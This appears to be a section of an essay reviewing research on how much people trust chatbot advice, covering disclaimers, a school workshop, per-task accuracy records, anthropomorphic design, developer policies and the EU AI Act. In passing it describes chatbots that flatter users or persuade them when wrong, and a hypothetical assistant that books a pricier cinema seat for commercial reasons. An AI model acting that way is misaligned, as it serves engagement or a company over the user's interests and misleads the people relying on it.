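A disclaimer takes a developer almost no effort to add, but the evidence on whether it works is mixed. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared a disclaimer with two more elaborate remedies. Its 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law-school admission test, saw GPT-4o's advice, which was right half the time, and answered again. Some saw a sentence reminding them to verify the information. Others saw red highlighting on words the model had given a low probability, or an argument that left them to work out which answer it supported. The table covers cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

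| Advice shown with | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 21 |

Highlighting and the implicit answer made people reject more advice, both right and wrong. The disclaimer seems to have helped people tell right advice from wrong, since they followed more of the former and less of the latter. Bo and colleagues measured this by dividing one rate by the other, and only the disclaimer clearly raised the ratio (p = 0.04).

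There are reasons to doubt that the disclaimer helped. Bo and colleagues tested three remedies on two tasks, so getting one result near the usual significance threshold by chance would not be surprising. On the second task, estimating how many beans were in a jar, no remedy improved the ratio. It's also hard to see how the same sentence under every answer could help people identify the wrong ones. Perhaps it led people to check the reasoning, which a careful reader can do with a logic puzzle but not with a photograph of a jar. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a permanent disclaimer.

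In an experiment in Germany, 508 adults read a conversation in which a chatbot gave accurate information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some first read a warning that the chatbot's data came from unknown sources and might be of poor quality. The warning did not detectably change how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the effect was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter. More than half of the participants failed a check on whether they had taken in the warning, but the results were similar when they were excluded.

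Everything the sunscreen chatbot wrote was true, so a warning that lowered its credibility more would have moved people towards under-trust. The experiment shows that people can ignore a general warning, but it doesn't show how the warning would have affected their belief in a false statement. A warning on a specific doubtful sentence would be more informative, provided the system could identify which sentences were doubtful. Placing hedges correctly requires the same ability.

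### Teaching

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop in a French middle school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong, and practised judging replies and improving their questions. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot, as did a group who had not taken the workshop. Each problem came with a suggested question to type in. The pupils didn't know that half of these questions left out information the chatbot needed.

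| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used a good suggested question | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Used a poor suggested question | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up after using a poor one | 59.2% | 27.9% |

The workshop pupils rejected more of the poor suggestions and only slightly more of the good ones. The difference between those two effects could be due to chance (p = 0.228), so the pupils might just have been more cautious in general. There is stronger evidence that they were better at telling good from poor when they judged the chatbot's replies, because they distinguished more sharply between replies to good questions and replies to poor ones (p = 0.012). They also did modestly better on the problems.

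Clerc and colleagues had to assign whole classes by timetable, and 27 pupils who took the workshop missed the test, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Two days is also a short time. But the study measured behaviour, which pupils' questionnaire answers about AI and about their own thinking did not reliably predict. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a model in training scored higher on AI literacy overall (55.2 against 51.4) but not on recognising when AI was trying to persuade them. Learning how a model works may not be the part of a lesson that helps people judge when to trust it.

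### Raising trust where it is too low

Almost all of these remedies are meant to reduce over-trust. When people wrongly ignore a drug checker, the obvious remedy is to give it a friendlier manner, but that would probably make them follow more of its false warnings as well as its correct ones.

Suppose the checker gives 1,000 alerts, 100 red and 900 yellow, and 90 of each colour are right. Overall, 18% of the alerts are right, so a user who ignores colour will give each alert an 18% chance of being right, although the figure is 90% for red alerts and 10% for yellow ones. If a warmer style adds 20 points to her trust in every alert, she will still under-trust red alerts by 52 points, and she will over-trust yellow ones by 28 points instead of 8. If the checker displays its record for each colour, her trust can rise to 90% for red alerts and fall to 10% for yellow ones.

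A chatbot could do the same for each type of task, with one figure for summarising a document and another for recalling court cases. Jones and colleagues give some reason to think people would use such records, since the students who learned which answers had been right adjusted their reliance to the chatbot's performance and the others didn't. However, those students saw the results one at a time, and may have learned more that way than they would from a percentage on a screen. A bad record also doesn't always stop people from relying on a chatbot. In one experiment, a consistently wrong chatbot still persuaded people 61% of the time when they were unsure of their own answer.

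The user also can't tell from a task's record which ten of the red alerts are false. She needs a reason she can check for each alert, such as a line stating what the two drugs do together and a link to the evidence. Somebody also has to compile the record by checking a sample of answers for each task, and do it again whenever the model changes.

### Design or education

Macrine argues that the correction has to come mostly from design. If the sense that somebody is there arises below the level at which facts can influence it, then labels, disclaimers and lessons will have weak and brief effects, and developers should remove the cues that trigger it. She compares a chat window with a code-completion tool. The same model can power both, but few people feel that the code-completion tool is somebody. The cues she would replace include voices, faces, names, apologies, humour and memory that carries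 over between sessions.

Her predictions about particular cues are less secure than her general point. She expects the word "I" to have a strong effect, yet in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, an experiment she cites in support, it had almost none. Removing cues can also lower trust that is deserved. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests cutting back on typing indicators and on text that appears word by word. In a second sunscreen experiment, with 1,059 people, the same text seemed more objective and credible when it unfolded gradually as a chat than when it appeared all at once, whether people thought it came from a chatbot or a scientist. The text was accurate, so showing it all at once would have made people believe good information less.

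Education could work even if people still feel that a chatbot is a person. A pupil with that feeling can still ask a follow-up question, just as a driver who feels safe still checks her mirror. The French workshop taught pupils a routine of this kind, and they followed it, at least for two days. Macrine's argument would count against education only if the feeling also stopped people from doing what they had learned.

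Design reaches people who will never attend a workshop, but it often depends on users already having the habit of checking. Fewer than a third of people opened one of Theta's sources, and many of Liao and Sundar's participants didn't use an optional checking button. Teaching people to open sources could make both designs more effective, but it can't help users whose chatbot provides no sources. The evidence favours designs that make checking easy over designs that only make a chatbot less likeable, and lessons in checking over lessons about neural networks.

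### What developers and the law require

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, asks them to avoid flattery and to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does. OpenAI ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking discourages models from hedging everything, because a hedged right answer ranks below a confident one. In October 2025 OpenAI added guidance that models should support users' ties to other people and not encourage isolation or emotional reliance.

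Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. Claude should convey exactly as much confidence as it has, tell no lies, even white ones, and never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Dependence on Claude is acceptable if the user would approve of it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but someone who has said she wants to improve may not be. Anthropic also tells Claude not to flatter people or try to maximise their engagement.

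These documents state aims but don't show users how often a model meets them. Neither document commits its company to showing users an accuracy figure for each kind of task. Both companies also keep many of the features Macrine would remove, including the use of "I" and a persona.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design systems that talk to people so that those people are clearly informed, by the start of the interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The duty does not apply if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. Providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, must also declare the system's accuracy in its instructions and ensure that the people overseeing it can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely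 on it. An ordinary chatbot answering a question about ibuprofen does not normally fall into that class.

Disclosing that a message comes from an AI changes how people rate it more reliably than how they act on it. In the second sunscreen experiment, people rated the source's trustworthiness at 5.11 out of 7 when they thought it was a chatbot and 5.64 when they thought it was a scientist, although the information was the same. AI labels also lowered ratings of medical advice and emotional support. But investors in Musso and Kappes's study still followed an AI about as much as a human, and participants in Tomaino's gave way to an AI more readily than to a human.

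People have a right to know whether they are talking to a machine, whatever this does to their trust. But disclosure is a weak remedy for over-trust. Most people who consult ChatGPT already know it is a machine, and a label that is the same on every answer doesn't help them tell which answers are reliable.

### The commercial incentive

Users tend to dislike the remedies that help them. Bo and colleagues found that all three remedies they tested made the advice seem less helpful, including the disclaimer that may have improved people's decisions. In *To Trust or to Think*, when the AI was wrong, people did best with the versions they trusted and liked least. A company that chooses between designs by asking users which they prefer will tend to remove these remedies and keep flattery, even if nobody there wants to mislead anyone.

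Sometimes the commercial interest is more direct. Dubiel and colleagues imagine asking a voice assistant for a cinema ticket. One version books it for $25. The other first mentions that the cinema reserves a seat in its luxury section by default, and finds one elsewhere for $18. They also propose that an assistant ask a customer why he is ordering fast food for the fourth time that week, which few delivery companies would want. They cite a study in which people were more likely to share their banking details with an agent that had a human-sounding name.

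Companies also have some incentive to build systems that admit doubt, because hospitals and law firms that are harmed by wrong answers have reason to prefer them. Those buyers can afford to test several systems before choosing one. Someone at home with a sore back can't, and if she notices few of a chatbot's mistakes, she has little reason to pay more for one that makes fewer. Published records of how often each chatbot is wrong would help her, but a company that chose its own test tasks could report its results on summaries and leave out those on court cases, so somebody else would have to choose the tasks.
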